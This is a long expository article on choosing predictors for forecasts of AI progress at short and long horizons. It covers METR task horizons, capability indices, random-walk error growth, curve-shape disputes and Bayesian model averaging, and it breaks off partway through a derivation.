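# Choosing predictor variables for short- and long-horizon forecasts of AI progress

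## What is forecast, with what, and how far ahead

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be at a later date, or when they will first pass a given threshold. Some forecasters extend measured trends, others survey experts, and many do both. Policy makers and safety researchers use the results to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Choosing variables is a recurring problem, because a variable's usefulness can depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Last month's test scores may be an excellent guide to the next model release but nearly worthless for the next decade. Investment moves slowly, so it may matter a good deal over ten years and hardly at all over three months.

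A forecaster might ask how capable the best AI will be at software work in three months, in two years and in ten years. The *target* is the quantity or event the forecaster wants to predict, here some measure of skill at software work. A *predictor*, or *indicator*, is a variable the forecaster uses to estimate the target. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about.

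*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the field, gives an old example from chess. Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. The line reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which turned out to be the right year. The target was the year programs would reach Kasparov's level, the predictor was past ratings, and the forecast horizon was about two years.

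A variable can be both a target and a predictor within one forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's Elo rating from its release date, then used that rating to estimate benchmark scores. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

### Pinning down the target

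"Software work" is too vague to forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want targets that are well specified and that people can later check without dispute. One possible target is the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source code projects, but people could still dispute which score counts, because scores depend on the scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and runs its commands). Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold using the same model reached 62.2%. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) raised a similar concern about hardware. He treated performance on an ordinary computer and performance on the world's largest cluster as different quantities, so he preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural.

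A wider gap separates benchmarks from jobs, so someone who forecasts a benchmark to learn about programmers' jobs has probably answered an easier question. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it than benchmark trends imply. This is one commentator's reading, but tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, give it some support. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful, even as AI kept improving on tasks that a computer can check.

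For the ten-year version, the target is often an event, and wording matters even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, separates the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment and from its visible effect on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The report also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year difference that few changes of predictor would produce.

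### Near, mid and long term

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call forecasts of less than two years near-term, those between two and five years mid-term, and those beyond five years long-term. They define these terms in a footnote because the expert consultation behind their paper had left "long-term" undefined. The cutoffs are convenient but arbitrary.

The further ahead forecasters look, the less they can already observe. Most of the models that companies will release within three months are probably in training or testing now. For two years ahead, some of the data centres are visible, but the training methods may change. For ten years ahead, very little about the systems is visible. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted seem to have recognised this difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average feasibility rating was 2.13 for the question of how effective long-term AI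 forecasting can be, compared with 3.35 across all the questions.

### Indicators of what AI can do

Output indicators measure the performance of finished systems. The simplest is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Scores are direct and mostly public, but each benchmark covers only a narrow band of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and further progress no longer shows. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model.

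A capability index gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. All the unknowns were fitted together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap, the method can compare two models that share no benchmark.

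The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is anchored at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. A 20-point rise therefore equals the gain between those two models. A single number also hides specialisation, which is a problem for a question about software. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defends the ECI more narrowly, arguing that an index can miss parts of real-world performance and still show a change in the pace of progress.

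Pimpale and colleagues use a simpler index called PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. It is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In the earlier work they cite, it captured about 80% of that variation.

METR's *task horizon* is an output indicator too, but its unit is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They timed professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks. The easiest took seconds, such as spotting the shell script in a list of four files; one of the harder ones, rewriting a trading tool to run on graphics chips, took eight hours. They then ran each model on the tasks about eight times and fitted

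p(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's task horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate of 80% the task horizon is four to six times shorter. The equation closely resembles the one for the capability index, except that difficulty comes from a stopwatch on humans instead of from the scores of the models.

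That makes the result easy to understand, but it assumes that human time tracks difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and found, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite but had timed people on only five of them; the other times were estimates. The November update added much longer tasks.

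METR calls the task horizon a "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with the forecast horizon because both are measured in units of time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended a trend in which the task horizon doubled about every seven months, and projected that it would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The forecast horizon here is the three to six years between 2025 and those dates. The month is how long the task takes people, and an AI may finish it far sooner.

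### Indicators of what goes into making it

Input indicators measure the resources that go into a system rather than its capabilities. The most familiar is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute allows larger models and more training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. A raw count can be misleading because developers often train a small model for longer than would be most efficient so that it costs less to run. Pimpale and colleagues adjust for this, but their count still omits the later stages of training and the compute that a model uses while answering.

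Algorithmic efficiency, another input, is how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same performance because of better methods. Researchers infer it by comparing models or by rerunning old methods. Multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain gives *effective compute*, so if compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms make it go three times as far, effective compute grows fifteenfold. But the gains may come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. A steady annual rate would describe such a history poorly, which is a real problem for ten-year forecasts.

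Investment pays for compute and staff, so it too is an input. Sarma and colleagues also treat it as an implicit forecast, since companies would be unlikely to spend this much without expecting a return. They are rightly wary of it, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions too, and a firm may spend mainly for fear of a rival. Revenue is harder to classify. It reflects what customers will pay for, which makes it an output, but it also funds the next round of inputs.

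Research labour is the human effort that goes into new methods. Brundage suggested measuring it in quality-adjusted research years, with funding as a possible substitute, as modellers of clean energy had done. Headcount is becoming a worse measure because AI now does part of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in a review of Claude's developer Anthropic, estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, the capabilities of today's models are an input to the next ones, so measures of capability are starting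 to serve as input indicators as well as output indicators.

### Stand-ins and outside evidence

Three families of predictors fit neither description. One is release date, which doesn't measure any property of a model but predicts performance fairly well. Pimpale and colleagues concede that a date has no inherent effect on performance and suggest that it stands in for growing compute and improving algorithms. They call it an "input variable", but only in the sense that it goes into their equation. A major advantage of release date is that everyone knows it. Its weakness is the implicit assumption that compute and algorithms will keep improving at the past rate, which is safer over three months than over ten years.

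Expert judgement, collected through surveys, forecasting platforms or structured panels, combines a person's own reading of output and input indicators with information that no dataset contains. It can cover targets for which no measurements exist. But experts have no track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast.

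Base rates measure how fast other technologies improved or how long they took to spread. Brundage notes that a simple exponential curve describes progress surprisingly well across many technologies. For deployment, Sarma and colleagues point to American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Whether AI belongs in the same class is open to dispute. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no evidence that the success of extrapolation with other technologies carried over to AI.

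### Selection, weight and uncertainty

A forecaster has three decisions to make about the candidate predictors, and they are easily confused. In the two-year version of the software question, for example, the possible predictors are release date, the ECI and training compute. One decision, selection, is whether to include compute at all. This often depends on which data are available. Pimpale and colleagues left compute out of their forecasts for software and cybersecurity agents because developers of most leading models no longer published it. Release date is also already a proxy for compute, so adding compute to a model that includes release date may add little information.

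Weighting determines how much a forecast based on compute should count relative to one based on the ECI. The weights alone don't determine how uncertain the combined forecast is. Suppose two models get equal weight. If they forecast task horizons of 90 and 110 hours, the average of 100 is a fair summary, give or take each model's own error. If they forecast 10 and 190 hours, the average is still 100, but the uncertainty range has to be very wide.

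Bayesian model averaging selects and weights predictors together. It combines the forecasts of several models, weighting each model by its probability given the data. A predictor's *inclusion probability* is the total weight of all the models that contain it. Disagreement between the models widens the range around the combined forecast. The predictors and their weights can differ with the forecast horizon. For example, training compute might get almost no weight in a three-month forecast of software skill but a large weight in a ten-year one.

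## How forecast error grows with distance

The simplest forecast extends the trend in the target's own past values. It requires estimates of the present level and the slope, and the errors from these estimates grow at different rates with the forecast horizon. This is the basic reason a predictor can matter little at three months and a great deal at ten years.

### Noise and slope

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the error for technologies whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. They take the logarithm of the cost, which turns steady percentage change into a straight line, and assume

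y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change (the slope) and n_t is a random shock with mean zero and variance s². This is a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent, so the series has no tendency to return to its old line after an unusual year. The same equation can describe the logarithm of a model's task horizon, with a positive slope.

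From now on, *h* is the forecast horizon in years, not the task horizon. The value *h* years ahead is

y_(t+h) = y_t + μh + (the sum of the next *h* shocks)

The forecaster knows neither μ nor the coming shocks. The forecast is therefore y_t + mh, with *m* standing for the estimated slope, or, to keep that letter free, y_t + μ̂h, where μ̂ is the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

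error = h(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next *h* shocks)

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to hs². The slope estimate averages *m* changes that each have variance s², so its own variance is s²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the slope by *h*, which multiplies the variance by h². Past shocks cause the slope error and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

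variance of the error = s²(h + h²/m)

The first term is noise and the second is error in the slope. Slope error's share of the total is h/(h + m). With six yearly changes to learn from, the numbers are as follows.

| Forecast horizon | Noise term | Slope term | Slope's share | Typical error, in units of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.01 | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.17 | 14.3% | 1.1 |
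| 2 years | 2 | 0.67 | 25.0% | 1.6 |
| 6 years | 6 | 6 | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 16.7 | 62.5% | 5.2 |

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. The forecaster also has to estimate *s* from the same six changes. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error, relative to the estimated s², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or about 1.7 here.

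An average of yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. Under this model, only a longer history improves the estimate of the slope, so testing more AI systems within the same six years does not help, although it may improve the estimate of the present level. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the field has produced many systems in a short time.

Kwa and colleagues instead fitted METR's trend with an ordinary regression of the logarithm of the task horizon on release date. A regression treats each model's distance from the line as temporary, so extra models do make the estimated slope more precise. The choice of method also changes where the forecast starts. OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run line (p = 0.006), so the regression predicts that later models will fall back towards the line, while a random walk forecast starts from o3. For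 technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

### Backtests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond then ran a *backtest*, which tests a forecasting method on past data using only what was known before each forecast. They used data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They based each forecast on five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

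The errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, so the typical error was about 40% larger. This is probably because the shocks are not independent. If good years tend to follow good years, the shocks cancel less and the errors grow faster. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year and could match the errors with θ = 0.63. But the estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value is partly an adjustment to fit the errors.

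Using the carry-over also improved the forecasts themselves, but only by a few percent, and the gain shrank as the forecast horizon grew. The best value of θ was 0.26 for forecasts one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten, so even a single parameter in a very simple model had a different best setting at each horizon.

Errors fell as Farmer and Lafond raised the number of past changes used in each forecast from 4 to 16. This suggests that the slopes were fairly stable on average, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if the slopes had changed often. At horizons beyond 11 years, however, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

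There are reasons to be careful about applying these results to AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole series, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last, so the selection probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been. Also, no technology in the sample improved as fast as the task horizon. DNA sequencing had the steepest slope, 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and the most noise, with *s* at 0.83. METR's long-run trend for the task horizon is about 1.2 a year. If the task horizon were as noisy as the cost of DNA sequencing, a forecast based on six years of data would typically be off by a factor of 2.5 after one year and about 70 after ten. These figures only illustrate the possible scale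 of the error, since nobody knows the right value of *s* for AI.

### Two doubling times for the task horizon

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the task horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days, using a larger set of tasks and only the data since 2024. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, according to its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Over *d* days, the task horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/207) at the slower rate and 2^(d/89) at the faster one.

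| Time ahead | Growth at 207 days | Growth at 89 days | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 3.4 times | 17 times | 5 |
| 3 years | 39 times | about 5,000 times | about 130 |

If the task horizon starts at ten hours, then after three years the slower trend reaches tasks that take a person a little over two working months, and the faster trend reaches tasks that take about 25 working years.

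An error in the starting level shifts a long-range forecast much less than an error in the growth rate does. Kwa and colleagues calculate that o1, an OpenAI model with a task horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings away from a task horizon of one working month, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true task horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long instead, the date would slip by 4.8 years.

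By contrast, a better measurement of the latest model would improve a three-month forecast far more than a better theory of growth. Over three months, the choice between the two doubling times changes the answer by a factor of only 1.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. At the 89-day rate, that interval corresponds to about 11 months of progress, which is too much uncertainty for a useful forecast of next quarter but matters little for a forecast of 2036.

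Naam's criticism of METR's chart involves both kinds of error. He estimates that tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time are 33 times longer in projections from benchmark scores than in OpenAI's own work. That gap is about five doublings, which would delay a milestone by 15 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one, if real work improves as fast as the benchmark. Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly, because OpenAI's figure grew much less between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, which is a much bigger problem for long forecasts. But four months is a very short record for estimating a slope. With that little data, the slope term in the random-walk formula is three times the noise term for a forecast just one year ahead.

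### Which slope to extend

The 89-day estimate can lie far outside the 166-to-240-day interval around the older estimate without contradicting it, because the interval doesn't account for the chance that the trend would change. Kwa and colleagues computed the interval by resampling tasks and test runs, so it reflects how precisely they had measured one trend. They attribute most of their real uncertainty to changes in the trend and to the difference between test tasks and ordinary work.

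The estimated doubling time also depended on the choice of data. It was 172 days when the shortest tasks were left out and only models from 2023 to 2025 were used, and about three months with 2024 models alone. On SWE-bench Verified it was about 70 days, but the annotators who supplied that benchmark's human times seem to have underestimated how long the easiest tasks take people, which makes growth look faster than it was.

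In the formula, the slope term is three times as large with two years of data as with six. The longer history would therefore be the better guide if the slope never changed, as it was for the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's study. But if the slope changed in 2024, the older data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies, and adding more old data does not correct this.

Whether the faster progress since 2024 will last depends on what caused it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it may have come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions. Growth will slow again if developers have already made the easy gains from this training, but the faster rate may continue if the method keeps working. Kwa and colleagues also expect limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and the automation of AI research to speed it up.

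METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace after October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts the acceleration but concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A single jump would bring all later milestones forward by the same amount, while a faster rate would bring distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

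People who accept a steeper slope still disagree about its cause. METR mainly credits AI-assisted research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. If they are right, the new rate will last only as long as spending keeps accelerating, whereas under METR's explanation, better models may keep speeding up the work on their successors. Both explanations imply nearly the same number for the next three months, so a short-term forecaster doesn't need to choose between them, but the cause is probably the most important thing to find out for a ten-year forecast.

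### When the line may not be straight

All of this assumes that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An error in the line's level stays the same size at every distance, and an error in its slope grows in proportion to *h*. If the trend bends steadily, missing the bend adds an error that grows with *h*², so it is a hundred times larger at ten years than at one.

The past data do little to rule out such a bend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, replaces METR's two-stage calculation with a single Bayesian model in which two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It then fits four possible paths for AI ability over time to the data behind METR's January 2026 estimates. The dates below are for a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

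| Path of ability | Growth of the task horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Free to bend either way; the fit bends upwards | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
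| Saturating | Levels off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The author connects the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. All four models fit about equally well. Their scores are within about six points of each other on a test of how well each predicts results left out of the fitting. Those results came from the same period as the rest, so the test is weak evidence about which curve to trust in 2030. The linear and quadratic paths reach the nearer threshold 10 months apart and the further one 31 months apart. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data gave essentially no information about it.

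The author acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact. A METR researcher objected in the comments that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or something slightly faster. When the author added the older models, the four fits were still within about three points of each other, although the early models created a kink that no smooth curve followed well.

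The reanalysis also contains an example of a level error. The author calculated dates for an 80% success rate in two ways, once for a task of average difficulty for its length and once for a randomly chosen task. The stricter second definition delays the linear model's date for one-month tasks by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, and delays its date for 125-year tasks by the same amount. METR's staff dispute the size of the gap between the two definitions, but a smaller or larger gap would still delay both dates equally.

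METR favors the exponential mainly because it is simple. Kwa and colleagues found that it explained at least 96% of the variation with two parameters, while a straight line in hours and a hyperbola both fitted badly. They thought a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise, because they had only 12 frontier models. Preferring the simpler curve is sensible for short forecasts, where extra flexibility adds little. Simplicity is a weaker reason to use the exponential for long forecasts, and Kwa and colleagues explain why it should eventually fail. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, at the chosen success rate and however long the task, would have an infinite task horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives, growth must have become faster than exponential at some point.

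### The case for a sigmoid

Growth may instead already be slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, and found that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. The paper was published in February 2026, the same month METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with an estimate twice the previous best.

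The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the task horizon, so a tenfold miss counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in hours. Predicting 20 seconds for GPT-2, which had a task horizon of two seconds, would be wrong by 18 seconds. A 10% miss for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about three hours, would be wrong by 18 minutes and would count 3,600 times as much once squared. The shape of the curve therefore depends mostly on the latest few models. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its exponential to minimise errors in hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that all their tests use the same data as the fitting.

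METR objects more generally to fitting a sigmoid at this stage. The left half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, and METR sees no evidence yet of a slowdown, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

A second model in the paper gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Ge and colleagues split capability into the base model and the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with o1 in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, and overall capability is the product of the two. They date the fastest growth of the base component to November 2024 and that of reasoning to June 2026. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids first grows exponentially and levels off only after the last component's growth has peaked. On this view, a long exponential trend consists of separate breakthroughs, each arriving before progress from the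 previous one runs out.

Someone who extends METR's line for ten years is assuming that new breakthroughs of similar size will keep coming. A better curve fit cannot settle whether they will, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the question requires knowledge of the field. The assumption makes little difference in the short run, since their projection and METR's stay close until about July 2026, five months after the paper appeared.

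### The ceiling of the task suite

The curves separate at about the point where METR's January task suite stops giving reliable measurements. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. To estimate a model's task horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little basis for setting an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

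Uncertain human completion times add to the error for long tasks, because METR estimated most of those times without timing anyone. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on the reanalysis, recalled that in a group of tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

The much longer tasks that METR added in November should raise the ceiling, but if a forecaster joins old scores from one suite to new scores from another, a shift in level between them can look like a change in slope. Running the old models on the new tasks solves this, but it isn't always possible. For the January suite, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. This shortened the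 comparable record, which makes the slope term in the error formula larger.

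## How Bayesian model averaging weights predictors

Forecasters of AI progress often have several plausible models and too little evidence to choose between them, as the disputes over METR's trend show. Choosing one anyway makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps all the candidates. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) describes how averaging changed conclusions about economic growth. Among influential studies that each considered only a few models, two concluded that good institutions were the only robust cause of development, and another concluded that trade was the dominant one. Later analyses averaged over many more models and found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered.

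### Models and their probabilities

A model here is a rule for forecasting the target from a particular set of predictors, usually a linear regression. Each predictor is either in or out, so *n* candidate predictors give 2^n models. Release date and training compute give four: neither, date only, compute only, and both. Twenty candidates give about a million models, and a hundred give about 10^30, which is too many to calculate one by one. Statisticians instead use a random search that typically adds or drops one predictor at a time and visits models in proportion to their probability.

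Each model M_k has a prior probability P(M_k), which the forecaster sets before looking at the data *y*. Bayes' theorem then gives its probability after the data:

P(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) P(M_k) / Σ_i p(y | M_i) P(M_i)

The sum covers all the models, so the probabilities add up to one. The term p(y | M_k) is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model gave to the data that occurred. Since nobody knows the model's coefficients θ_k in advance, it is an average over all the values they might have:

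p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k

Here p(θ_k | M_k) is the prior on the coefficients, which describes how plausible each value was beforehand. The forecast for a future value y_f averages the models' own forecasts:

p(y_f | y) = Σ_k P(M_k | y) p(y_f | y, M_k)

The result is a full probability distribution. Its mean is the weighted average of the models' means. Its variance has two parts, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) show in *Forecast combinations*. With w_k for a model's weight, μ_k and σ_k² for the mean and variance of its forecast, and μ for the combined mean,

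variance = Σ_k w_k σ_k² + Σ_k w_k (μ_k − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the average of the models' own uncertainties, and the right-hand sum comes from their disagreement.

A predictor's inclusion probability is the sum of P(M_k | y) over the models that contain it, and is often more informative than the probability of any one model. Steel describes an analysis of British inflation from 1865 to 1991 with 20 candidate predictors. The most probable model had only 20% of the total probability, so selecting it alone would have ignored the models that shared the other 80%.

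### An example with three models

In an invented example, a forecaster has 20 quarters of data on AI software skill and gives three models equal prior probability. The first uses recent benchmark scores, the second uses recent benchmark scores and training compute, and the third uses training compute alone. Their log marginal likelihoods, which are their total log scores, are −20, −21 and −24.

The equal priors cancel, so the weights are proportional to e^(−20), e^(−21) and e^(−24). Dividing each by e^(−20) gives 1, 0.368 and 0.018. These add up to 1.386, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

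| Model | Log score | Weight | Forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent scores only | −20 | 0.72 | 60 |
| Recent scores and compute | −21 | 0.27 | 62 |
| Compute only | −24 | 0.01 | 70 |

Recent scores have a posterior inclusion probability of 0.72 + 0.27 = 0.99, and compute has 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.28. Each predictor was in two of the three models, so both had a prior inclusion probability of 0.67.

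The combined forecast is 60.7. If each model's own forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined one has a standard deviation of 3.3. The compute-only model contributes more than half of the added variance, despite its weight of 1%, because its forecast is so far from the others.

### The penalty for an extra variable

The model with both predictors got a lower score than the model with recent scores alone, even though it could have matched that model by setting the coefficient on compute to zero. This is because the marginal likelihood measures a model's average fit over the coefficient values its prior allows, rather than its best fit. Most of the values allowed for the compute coefficient forecast badly, which lowers the average. An extra variable therefore has to improve the fit enough to make up for this.

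The size of the penalty depends on the priors. Steel mainly discusses the *g-prior* for coefficients, which is centred on zero and whose width depends on a single number, *g*. A small *g* pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero, and a large one leaves them close to their ordinary regression values. A common prior over models includes each predictor independently with the same probability *q*. A model with *a* of the *n* predictors then has prior probability q^a (1 − q)^(n−a), which is 1/2^n for every model if *q* is 0.5.

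With these priors, the odds of model A, which has *a* predictors, against model B, which has *b*, are

[q/(1 − q)]^(a−b) × (1 + g)^((b−a)/2) × [(1 + g(1 − R_A²)) / (1 + g(1 − R_B²))]^(−(T−1)/2)

where *T* is the number of observations and R² is the share of the target's variation that a model explains. The factor with *q* is the prior preference for larger or smaller models, the middle factor penalises extra variables, and the long one rewards fit. With 24 observations, *q* at 0.5 and *g* at 24, a common choice that makes the prior worth about one observation, each extra variable divides the odds by 5. If the smaller model explains 75% of the variation, a model with one more variable has to explain about 79% to break even.

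*Synergy in fertility forecasting* (2020) avoids writing out a prior for the coefficients by approximating the weights with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds log *T* to a model's badness of fit for each parameter, where *T* is the number of observations. Each extra parameter therefore divides the model's weight by the square root of *T*. With 24 observations the divisor is 4.9, which is almost the same penalty.

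Giving every model the same prior probability amounts to a strong assumption that around half of the candidate predictors belong in the model, because most of the possible models are about that size. With 67 candidates, there is one model with no predictors, about 870 million with seven, and about 10^19 with 33. Treating *q* as unknown and giving it its own prior weakens this assumption considerably.

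The width of the coefficient prior can matter even more. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that making an already vague prior on one coefficient ten times wider hardly changes the coefficient's estimate but divides the model's probability by about ten. If the forecaster in the example widened the prior on the compute coefficient this much, compute's inclusion probability would fall from 0.28 to 0.04, with the same data and almost the same forecasts from each model.

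Steel says that collecting more data does not remove this sensitivity and recommends estimating *g* as well. In three economic datasets, the best-supported values of *g* were between 15 and 50, while a popular fixed rule would have set it between 1,190 and 4,489. Steel reports that with a large fixed *g*, inclusion probabilities changed sharply after small revisions to national income data, and that estimating *g* greatly reduced the problem. Inclusion probabilities could easily shift in the same way with AI data, since METR has already revised its estimates.

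### Why these are short-horizon weights

The marginal likelihood looks like a verdict on how well a model explains the whole record, but it can also be written as a series of forecasts. For three observations, the rules of probability give

p(y_1, y_2, y_3 | M) = p(y_1 | M) × p(y_2 | y_1, M) × p(y_3 | y_1, y_2, M)

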